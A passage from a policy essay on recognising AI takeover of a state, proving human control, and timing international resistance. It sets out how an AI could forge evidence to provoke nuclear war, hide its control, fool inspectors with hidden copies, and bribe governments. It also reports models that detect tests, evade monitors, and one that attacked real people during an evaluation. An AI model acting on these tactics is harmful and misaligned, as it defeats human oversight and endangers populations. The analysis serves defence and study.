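A third party could also fabricate the evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency quickly found they were forged. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. A capable AI would be unlikely to make such an obvious mistake.

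An AI might also have its own reasons to forge evidence. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) applies an old idea from nuclear strategy to AI systems that pay for their own computing and operate without human involvement. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two nuclear states because it expects to benefit. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group. Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear weapons policy, argues that it could now be an AI, and that the AI might not need to access any nuclear system.

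In one of his examples, an AI poses online as a human analyst who studies state B's missiles. The account is at first always right, so journalists quote it and state A's intelligence services follow it. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that B has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. A's analysts trust the account because of its record, so A raises its readiness.

This example shows a weakness in the usual practice of judging sources by their track record. An honest expert and a patient deceiver could both be right forty times in a row, so the record proves that the source has good information but does little to show whether it is honest. A deceiver could publish accurate reports on B's data centers for years and then falsely announce that B's president had lost control of them.

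Panda also suggests that an AI might hire militias to start violence on a disputed border, or forge messages from one government to the other. If two nuclear states were trying to regulate the computers the AI depended on, it might attack one state online and make the other look responsible, so that both would be too busy with the crisis to continue.

His last example is the closest to a false alarm about a captured state. Two nuclear states, A and B, are deep in a crisis when A detects an independent AI in its networks. A cannot determine who runs the AI, and under pressure its leaders come to believe that B does. They might equally conclude that the AI controls B. Either belief could lead A to attack a government that had nothing to do with the intrusion. Demanding that B call off the AI would not help, because B could not do it, and A might take B's failure as a refusal or as proof that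 B's leaders had lost control.

Panda accepts that people can debate how plausible each scenario is, and that a reasonably well-aligned AI should not deliberately cause a nuclear war. An AI that depended on data centers and power stations would also have reason to avoid a war that could destroy them. It might still start a crisis that it believed it could keep small.

### Checks and what they cost

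The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended that, on the most important questions, analysts stop trying to reach a single conclusion. Instead, they should describe each major explanation in full and estimate both the probability that it is correct and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

The board listed three explanations for the events of 1983 and 1984. Soviet leaders might have been making propaganda, exaggerating the threat because of problems at home, or really afraid of an attack. The board thought an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have considered the last explanation the least likely. But wrongly rejecting it was the most dangerous mistake, because the United States might then have frightened the Soviets further with its exercises. If the United States had wrongly accepted it, it would only have behaved more cautiously, which would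 have done little harm.

The choice would be harder if a government suspected that an AI controlled a rival state, because either mistake could be disastrous. The board's method would still help the government find measures that do little damage whether or not the suspicion is correct, as Perroots did when he left American aircraft at their normal readiness.

Other checks would catch different errors. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

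| Check | False alarms it could catch | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Officers also report signs they looked for and did not find, and say what they believe | Reports written to satisfy headquarters | Almost none |
| Someone traces each important claim to its original source | Chatbot errors and crude forgeries | Hours to days |
| A second team reviews the evidence without using the same AI model | Errors that several agencies share | Days |
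| Analysts compare all the main explanations and the harm of rejecting each | Overconfidence in one explanation | Days, or weeks without preparation |
| The government asks its rival for an explanation | Misread exercises and purchases | Hours to weeks |
| Allies or an international body examine the evidence | Bad-faith accusations and better forgeries | Weeks to months |

The first two checks take so little time that a government would rarely have a good reason to skip them. Tracing the claim to its source was enough to stop the boarding of the Chinese ship, even with aircraft already in the air. Tracing would not expose a false claim if an AI had also forged the original record.

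The last two checks carry risks besides delay. Asking the rival for an explanation would warn an AI in control there that foreigners were suspicious, and the AI might write the reply. Sharing evidence could expose an informant, and allies may doubt even a true warning, as some did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Outside review also does not guarantee restraint. The atomic agency announced on March 7, 2003 that the Niger documents were forgeries, and the invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

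A government could save time by requiring fewer checks for measures that are easier to undo. After a few days of checking, it might stop chip shipments for a month while it consulted its allies, since it could resume shipments if the alarm proved false. Before launching an attack, it would have reason to complete every check on the list, because nobody could reverse the attack. But if a captured state knew that its rivals always spent three months on those checks, it would know it had three months to prepare.

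## What an AI could hide and how humans could prove they are in charge

An AI that had captured a state might know what would alarm foreign governments and try to avoid it. This possibility supports a pessimistic argument:

1. An AI able to capture a state could foresee which signs foreign governments watch for.
2. It could suppress the revealing signs and imitate the ordinary ones.
3. It would have a reason to keep doing both for as long as other countries could stop it.
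4. A captured state would therefore look normal.

Even if every step of the argument were right, it would give nobody a reason to suspect a particular country. States governed by humans also look normal, so looking normal would not change the probability that an AI is in control. But the argument would mean that watching a state could never reveal that an AI had captured it.

### What an AI could foresee

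An AI could learn many of the signs from published research, including the work on data centers and digital traces. It could infer others from foreign complaints, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests. An AI that was good at hacking might also read foreign analysts' private lists.

An AI would have more trouble finding out which facts a foreign intelligence service already had. In the 1970s, American submarines tapped a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. Soviet officers knew that the United States wanted to intercept their communications, but they trusted this cable. The taps kept working until Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the National Security Agency, sold the secret to the KGB in 1980.

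Governments could protect this advantage by keeping some indicators secret. If an intelligence service tracked 200 of a rival government's habits, and an AI guessed 150 of them and kept those steady, the other 50 could still change. But outside experts could not criticize secret indicators, and allies would have to take any resulting warning on trust.

### Forged leaders

A leader's words and image are among the easiest things to forge. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a television channel's website. In it he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, and Zelensky answered it the same day with one of his own.

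By September 2024, forgers could impersonate an official in a live video call. Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him about the American election and missile strikes on Russia.

Forgers still use plain text. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) reports that Metreweli blamed Russia for a fake transcript of a call between British Prime Minister Andy Burnham and French President Emmanuel Macron.

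The real person could deny these forgeries because the forgers did not control that person's other ways of communicating. An AI that ran all of a government's official communications could forge a message and then block or rewrite the denial. The leader would have to reach foreigners another way, such as speaking to an ambassador in person.

Synthetic video also makes genuine video less convincing. Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and gave a stiff New Year's address on video. Some of his opponents called it a deepfake, and a week later soldiers who cited the address as a sign of his unfitness tried to seize power. Forensic analysts found no evidence of manipulation, and Bongo later appeared in public. As forgeries improve, any video becomes weaker evidence about whether humans are in charge.

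### Why some evidence is harder to hide

Heat, electricity use and imported equipment are harder to fake than speeches. Computers give off heat regardless of what officials report, and trading partners keep their own records of what they sold. An AI could reduce or disguise some of this evidence, but it would have to keep the remaining records consistent for years.

Suppose that foreigners can compare 20 kinds of evidence about a captured state, and that each has a 0.5% chance of revealing a contradiction in any month. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting through three years without one is

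0.995^(20 × 36) = 2.7%.

A contradiction would not necessarily reveal the AI, however. Human governments often publish conflicting figures because their agencies make mistakes or lie to one another. The AI would only have to avoid the kinds of contradiction that human governments rarely produce.

Britain showed in the Second World War that a deceiver can control many sources at once. Its security service caught or recruited nearly every German spy in the country and used many of them to send false reports. Before and after the Normandy landings in 1944, these agents helped persuade German commanders that the main attack would come at Calais. The British could read German intelligence messages, so they knew which lies the Germans believed. Germany had few independent ways to check the reports, because its aircraft could photograph little of Britain. AI control of a state would be harder to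 disguise if foreign governments had good satellites and trade records, but an AI that could read their intelligence reports would also know which lies they believed.

People who know that an AI controls their state could reveal it. If 500 people knew, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of convincingly telling a foreign government, the chance of at least one disclosure within five years would be 92%. With only 20 people, it would fall to about 10%. An AI that had replaced or deceived most officials could be much closer to the 20-person case.

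Secrets can also last a long time even when thousands of people know parts of them. The Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons program in 1973, after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed that explanation. Foreigners learned the scale of the program behind the leak only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in the outbreak.

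To stay hidden, the AI would also have to give up some of what it wanted. If it wanted more data centers, it could build only as many as a human government plausibly would. If it governed exactly as its human predecessors had, nobody abroad would notice, but it would gain little from being in control. A patient AI might accept this for years while it prepared for one decisive move. The pessimistic argument is therefore stronger for an AI that can wait than for one that needs to build something large and visible soon.

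### AI systems that suspect a test

Current AI models often consider whether someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or responses from software tools can reveal a test.

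The 96% figure supports the idea that a capable AI would think about its observers, but it does not show that the model could tell a test from real work. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of ordinary tasks, its suspicion would be only 1.07 times as likely in tests as in ordinary tasks. At 5%, it would be about 19 times as likely, and the model would be very good at recognizing tests.

A model may also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal processing to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a specific choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how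 much.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved badly even while it believed it was in a simulation. During one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, it attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

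These results weaken the assumption that an AI would always behave well when it suspected that someone was watching. They are less reassuring about an AI trying to keep control of a country. A visit by foreign engineers to a data center would be an obvious test, and the AI could prepare for it. Observations it did not expect would be more informative. If the AI behaved well whenever it suspected that someone was watching, constant suspicion would restrain it.

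### Observers with their own AI

Foreign governments would have capable AI too. They could use it to compare a rival's trade figures with those of dozens of partners, or to look for changes across years of decrees and satellite images. To keep the takeover hidden, a captured state would have to deceive every government doing this.

AI developers already use one AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to the AI Security Institute, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past monitors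 that could see only their actions.

A foreign government would usually have even less evidence than those monitors. It would see some of the rival state's policies, but never the AI's individual actions or reasoning. The foreign government's own AI could still find inconsistencies that human analysts had missed, though people would need to check them carefully, as the mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo showed.

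### From watching to asking

Governments could also ask a rival to prove that humans are in charge. Such a request is most useful if a human government would find the proof much easier to give than an AI would. Let B be the benefit of convincing foreigners, such as an end to sanctions. Let H be what the proof would cost a human government, and A what it would cost an AI in control. If both act on these costs, the human government will comply and the AI will refuse when

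H < B < A.

Foreigners learn nothing if B is greater than both costs, because both will comply, or if B is smaller than both costs, because both will refuse.

Refusal is hard to interpret because human governments often reject requests that seem reasonable to others. When Emmanuel Macron visited Vladimir Putin in February 2022, he reportedly refused a Russian coronavirus test to keep Russia from getting his DNA. Saddam Hussein did not cooperate fully with weapons inspectors, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction.

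A captured state might be more willing than a human government to agree to a test that was easy to pass. Suppose 80% of captured states would agree to a certain test, but only 40% of human governments would, because the others found it insulting. If a state agreed, observers should then double their odds that it was under AI control.

### Meetings without devices

A visiting head of government could meet the rival's leader in a room with no phones, earpieces or aides. This would prove that the leader was a living person, not just a figure on video, and could hold a conversation without prompting. But she might not be the one making the state's decisions, and her opinions might have come from an AI's briefings.

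Even if the state then failed to deliver something she had promised, that would not prove AI control. In July 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia met near Björkö, in the Gulf of Finland, and signed a defensive alliance. Both were powerful rulers, but neither had consulted his government properly. Their ministers later objected, and the treaty never took effect.

An AI might even welcome a private meeting, because a leader who sincerely shared its views would be its best advocate. A human government might refuse one because its officials feared that its leader would promise something foolish, as the Russian and German ministers had reason to fear.

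### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline for coded text messages in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying toward a damaged American ship, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for an attack.

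Such a link proves that a message came from someone with access to the right equipment and codes, but not that the person named at the bottom wrote it. A voice link would add little assurance, because software can now imitate voices. RealityTest, a benchmark the AI Security Institute published in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in both text and speech, but a misaligned AI impersonating a president would have an obvious reason to lie.

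An unanswered hotline would not prove much either. In March 1969, during border fighting with China, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator reportedly called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

Governments are still creating these links. In June, Gulf Times' *Qatar, Russia in direct crisis hotline* (2026) reported that Qatar and Russia had agreed to set up a channel for immediate notification during crises. At the Doha Forum on December 5, 2026, MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, called for cooperation with China on hotlines for AI emergencies and reporting of AI incidents. She argued that the two sides "need not agree on everything" to do this, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants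 to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She announced no agreement or timetable.

In the official transcript of *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) also described the value of quiet channels with adversaries, who she said were often just as worried about the changes in the world. Such channels could be most useful before an AI gained control. For example, a Chinese official could tell Britain that an AI system had started to ignore instructions. Britain could not easily get that evidence from satellites, and it might be able to help.

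Foreign governments could still use a hotline to reach an AI that had already captured a state. They might want to do this to threaten the AI or offer it something, but they could not trust a reassuring answer.

### Human steps in military command

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The principle is important, but the statement covered only nuclear use and set up no inspections, and an AI that already spoke for a state could make the same promise.

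Physical arrangements are better evidence of human control than promises. China, for example, kept most of its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles for decades, so crews had to bring them together before a launch. Foreign satellites had some chance of seeing the crews do this. Inspectors might also confirm that a launcher required two people to turn keys and that nobody could bypass them through a network connection.

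These checks would prove that people had to take part in a launch, but not that they had enough information to refuse. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were coming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. If the system had shown him hundreds of missiles, with matching radar data, he might have decided differently. An AI that controlled everything a launch crew saw could get them to turn their keys willingly.

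A human government might still refuse inspections because details of its launch procedures could help an enemy prevent it from retaliating. An AI might accept them if it thought it could deceive the crews. Foreigners would still benefit from the arrangement whoever governed, because an AI would have to deceive hundreds of people to launch its missiles.

Metreweli also wants people to remain involved in all key decisions, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Outsiders could check a promise to do this more easily for a missile than for a budget, because a minister's signature on a budget would not show who had decided what was in it.

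### Inspecting data centers

Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data center and look for hidden connections to other networks. They could also check whether the computers were doing the work the government had declared. The 2025 study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and programs that protect whistleblowers. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or still need demanding tests.

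Inspectors could, for instance, rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results. If a fraction c of the work is not what the government declared, and each false piece fails the comparison, then checking k pieces finds at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − c)^k.

If 1% of the pieces of computing work don't match their declared descriptions, inspectors who check 300 pieces at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. This method could reveal a secret training run. It would reveal AI control of the state less easily, because the AI might exercise that control through work the government had openly declared, such as writing the president's briefings. Every sampled piece could then match its description.

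Inspectors could examine the AI itself, but they have no reliable way to determine its goals. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on November 29, 2026, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. An honest government therefore could not prove that its AI was aligned, because it would not be certain itself.

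Checks before a government adopts a system could be more useful, since the system would have less control over the results. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Metreweli used her Doha speech to urge American and Chinese AI companies to let outside experts test new models before releasing them. Britain also wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

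The Prime Minister's Office sets out four aims for the compact in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

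The compact could make capture less likely if it gave outside experts real access to models. As Britain has described it so far, the compact concerns developers more than governments and includes no procedure for proving that humans run a particular state.

A human government might keep inspectors out because its data centers hold military secrets and foreign engineers could learn from its chips. An AI in control of a state might let inspectors in if it had copies of itself elsewhere, on chips that nobody abroad had traced.

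### Switching the system off

Foreign governments would learn most by asking the state to switch off its main AI system for a week while foreign inspectors watched. The inspectors could control the power supply, and satellites could confirm that the cooling equipment had stopped. If the ministries kept working without the system, the office-holders would have shown that they could overrule it.

Suppose that 30% of human governments would agree to the shutdown and complete it, but only 3% of captured states would. If the probability of AI control was 10% beforehand, a successful shutdown would reduce it to about 1%. A refusal would raise it only to 13%, because most human governments would refuse too. The test could therefore provide much stronger evidence of human control than of AI control.

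Hidden copies would weaken even this result, because an AI that could keep directing the state from another site might let the inspectors switch off the copy they knew about. Inspectors could respond by asking for decisions the AI would dislike during that week, such as an order to sell the site's chips abroad, and then checking that the chips had left the country.

Human leaders would have good reasons to hesitate before shutting down AI systems to prove they were in charge. A shutdown could interrupt hospitals and air defenses, and it would show rivals how much the country depended on AI. Two rivals could reduce the risk by switching off comparable systems in the same week, with inspectors from a neutral country at both sites. Each government would then have to provide the same proof it wanted from the other.

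## Whether recognition would come in time to organize resistance

If a rival government refused every test of human control, other governments would have to respond without knowing whether humans still ruled it. How much this uncertainty would hurt them depends on why states resist one another.

### Do outsiders need to know who rules?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that states balance against power by arming themselves or forming alliances when another state becomes too strong. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." His examples included the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He expected states to balance even against a well-meaning power, because they would worry about how it might behave later. On this view, a government whose rival was growing dangerously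 strong would have to arm whether a person or an AI ruled the rival state.

Walt (1988) argued in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* that states balance against threats. The threat a state poses depends on its power, its proximity, its ability to attack and what others think it intends. Walt based this on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, but he also pointed to the world wars. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent about 4.5 times as much on defense as Germany. Although they were stronger than Germany, they united against it because its aggression made it more dangerous.

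If Walt is right, an AI could delay resistance by hiding its intentions. He noted that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once events had removed any doubt about Hitler's aims. A captured state that kept signing agreements and paying its debts could keep other governments unsure of its aims for years.

Waltz's theory gives governments a reason to protect their networks and strengthen their armed forces before they know who rules a rival. But an AI takeover would not immediately give the rival more tanks or factories, so governments that watched only its power would react late. Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when balancing would happen. Knowing that an AI ruled the rival would warn governments earlier and also affect which threats and offers they made.

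### Deterring and bargaining with an AI

Nuclear states deter one another partly by threatening cities and leaders. An AI might not care about a city's residents, and it could replace a president who was killed. But at first it would need people to run its power stations and repair its computers, so a threat to the cities where they lived might deter it. The threat would become less effective as robots took over that work.

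Governments could instead threaten data centers and power plants. But an AI with copies abroad might expect to survive such an attack, and outsiders who did not know its goal could not be sure which losses it would try to avoid.

The risk of broken promises would also change. A human leader may lose office, and a successor may abandon a treaty. An AI that expected to rule for a century might keep its word to protect its reputation, or only until it no longer needed anything from other countries. It would have reason to distrust human governments, whose policies can change after an election.

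Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war to examine whether the two sides could reach a deal. In this model, they can fight over a set of resources or divide them. Because fighting destroys some of the resources, there is normally a division that both would prefer to war.

Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of winning everything, and a war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the total. The AI would prefer any share above 30% to fighting, and the humans would prefer giving it any share below 50% to fighting. A deal that gave the AI 40% would suit both. But if the AI thought its chance of winning was 60% and the humans thought it was 30%, the AI would demand at least 50% and the humans would offer at most 40%.

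Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyze information very differently. Rapid AI progress creates another problem. If the AI's chance of winning a war would rise from 40% this year to 80% next year, it could then demand at least 70% of what is at stake, whatever it had promised. The humans could expect 50% from fighting now, after wartime losses, but no more than 30% if they waited. They might therefore attack even though a fair deal was available.

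He also argues that enemies rely on their similarities to limit wars. Each side can agree to spare the other's cities because both have cities, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. A captured state would have all three, so its AI could agree to spare foreign cities in return for the safety of its own, though it might care much less about that bargain than its enemies did. The AI could also hold its population hostage, because foreigners would not want to kill the people they hoped to free.

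Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He compares a conflict with a vastly stronger system to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses so little by fighting that it has no reason to bargain. If a captured state's AI kept improving, other governments would eventually lose the chance to make a deal.

### The timing condition

Resistance can succeed only if

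time to notice + time to confirm + time to persuade allies + time to act < T,

where T is the time between the start of the takeover and the point of no return, after which outside states can no longer stop or contain the captured state.

Nobody knows how long T would be, so the table shows three possibilities, with invented but plausible delays. It assumes that each step begins only when the previous one ends, and that a fast takeover is easier to notice because it causes more disruption.

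| | Takeover in two weeks | Takeover in six months | Takeover in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 days | 2 months | 36 months |
| Confirm | 21 days | 3 months | 12 months |
| Persuade allies | 28 days | 4 months | 8 months |
| Act | 14 days | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total | 66 days | 12 months | 68 months |
| T | 14 days | 6 months | 60 months |

Under these assumptions, resistance comes too late in all three cases. It comes too late even in the five-year case because a slow takeover would be so hard to notice. That case is the closest, though, and if analysts noticed the takeover after two years instead of three, the total would fall to 56 months, just in time.

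Governments could also save time by agreeing in advance on what evidence would be enough and how they would respond. If this cut the persuasion time in the five-year case to two months and the time to act to three, the total would fall to 53 months, leaving seven months to spare.

Preparation alone would not be enough in the six-month case. Even if persuading allies and acting took only two weeks each, the total would be six months, as long as the takeover itself, so the governments would have to act before confirming their suspicion. They could then have their first measures in place after three months and use the other three to look for better evidence.

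In the two-week case, governments would need longer to notice and confirm the takeover than the AI would need to complete it. Governments could respond in time only with measures that worked within days, such as cutting network links. Stopping chip exports would achieve almost nothing, because the AI would already have the chips it needed for those two weeks.

### How fast AI is improving

Rapid AI progress could shorten T, because a captured state might improve its AI during the takeover. Rapid progress would also leave governments less time to prepare before a takeover began.

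On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

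The update relied mainly on a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

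Their earlier forecasts had also moved a great deal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that planned around any one of these forecasts would soon have had to revise its plans.

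The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks humanity could realistically pass a point of no return that year, though he considers it unlikely. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

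Mowshowitz distinguishes four dates: when a capable system exists, when it affects the physical world, when humans can no longer change the outcome, and when a takeover becomes visible. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts concern the first date and do not estimate how long an AI would need to gain control of an army or a power grid.

Suppose that T would be 18 months at the historical rate of AI progress and that foreign governments need 12 months to respond. If everything in the takeover happened twice as fast, T would be nine months and the governments would respond too late. T would probably shrink by less than half, because faster AI research would not double the speed of building power stations. Foreign analysts could also use better AI to work faster, but it would speed up parliaments and alliances less.

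### The warning about Ukraine

In 2021 the United States had strong evidence that Russia would invade Ukraine and still struggled to persuade its allies. American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political leadership, intelligence services and military, according to Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022). In October, President Biden's advisers briefed him on Vladimir Putin's preparations. The Washington Post's *The secret planning that kept the White House a step ahead* reported that around the G20 summit at the end of that month, the Americans described their secret evidence in detail to Britain, France and Germany. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, almost four months later.

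When Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, presented the case at one meeting that Russia would invade Ukraine, only Britain and the Baltic states were fully convinced. According to a *Washington Post* account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), the French and German governments remembered the false American claims about Iraq. Some officials also recalled that the United States had just overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would survive. The Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva reports that French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Olaf Scholz still believed in February that they could dissuade Putin, and both went to Moscow to try.

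Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe the warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a success overall, but note that both President Zelensky's administration and French defense intelligence misjudged Russia's plans until the invasion began. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, found that the CIA and MI6 correctly foresaw the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly.

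AI control would be harder to prove than Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, for at least two reasons. First, about 150,000 Russian troops surrounded Ukraine, and anyone with commercial satellite images could see many of them. AI control might not produce such visible evidence. Second, Putin had to tell more and more officials about his plans, and they had to tell others. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that the Americans had more likely intercepted the communications of some of those people than those of Putin himself. An AI that sent its orders directly to machines would not have to tell so many people.

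Sharing evidence is also risky. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how the Biden administration had to weigh what it hoped to achieve by sharing intelligence against the risk of exposing its sources and methods. If a government sent evidence of AI control to 30 allies, and the AI could read one ally's files, the AI would learn which signs to hide.

The effort was still worthwhile. Although it had not gone smoothly, NDU Press (2023) judged that it had probably laid the foundation for a faster response to the invasion. Allies who had doubted the forecast imposed major sanctions within days of the attack. But it took the invasion itself to convince them, and a captured state might do nothing so obvious until it was too late to resist.

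### Why states respond late

Persuading foreign leaders would not guarantee that they acted. In *Unanswered Threats*, the political scientist Randall Schweller calls a failure to respond properly to a threat "underbalancing". The term covers states that do not recognize the danger, choose not to react, or respond too weakly or unwisely. He thinks fragmented states are the most likely to underbalance, especially when domestic politics constrains their leaders.

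The book version of *Unanswered Threats* develops this into a theory with four domestic variables. Leaders have to agree that there is a threat and on what to do about it, and they have to be able to work together. Their society has to be united enough to bear the costs, and the government has to be secure enough to impose them. France in the 1930s had trouble with all of these, as governments changed often and the left and right feared each other as well as Germany.

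A warning about AI control could divide a government in the same way. Suppose a country governed by a coalition sells a fifth of its exports to the suspected state. The defense minister wants an embargo, but the trade minister calls the intelligence speculation, exporters threaten to close factories, and a small party says it will leave the coalition if prices rise. The prime minister might believe the warning and still approve only a committee to study it.

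Schweller's theory explains why some states respond late, but it does not show that all of them must. Some governments acted promptly on the Ukraine warning, and Britain and France did eventually fight Germany. But those two countries had years to correct their mistake, and governments facing a captured state could not count on having that long.

### Buying off and dividing opponents

A captured state could make delay more attractive by offering other countries a share of its gains. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) argued that states often "bandwagon", or join a stronger state, in the hope of profit, even when no one threatens them. For example, the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939 and received eastern Poland and freedom to act in the Baltic states.

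An AI could offer more than territory. It might give one government a new medicine, sell another cheap automated factories and help a third win an election. It could tailor each offer to the leader who received it. It could also threaten to withdraw its software from countries that already depended on it.

An AI that controlled a state could defeat some forms of resistance by winning over a single foreign government. Suppose five countries make equipment that the state needs for its chip factories, and the state can manage if any one of them keeps selling. If each country has an independent 80% chance of joining an embargo, the chance that all five join is only 33%. If any three were enough to make the embargo work, the chance that at least three join would be 94%. Resisting governments would therefore do better to choose measures that a few of them could carry out without the rest.

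Bribery could also expose the AI. A government that received an unusually generous offer might ask why, especially if it learned that its neighbors had received similar offers. But a human ruler might make the same offers for ordinary reasons, and a leader who had accepted a secret favor would be reluctant to discuss it.

### Rehearsing a crisis without a known attacker

RAND has tested how people might respond to an AI crisis when they do not know who caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. In groups of 11 to 14, they spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers.

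The exercise began with a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. The participants did not know who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals had carried out the attack, spread through computer networks around the world, and begun taking over factories.

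In every run, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks |

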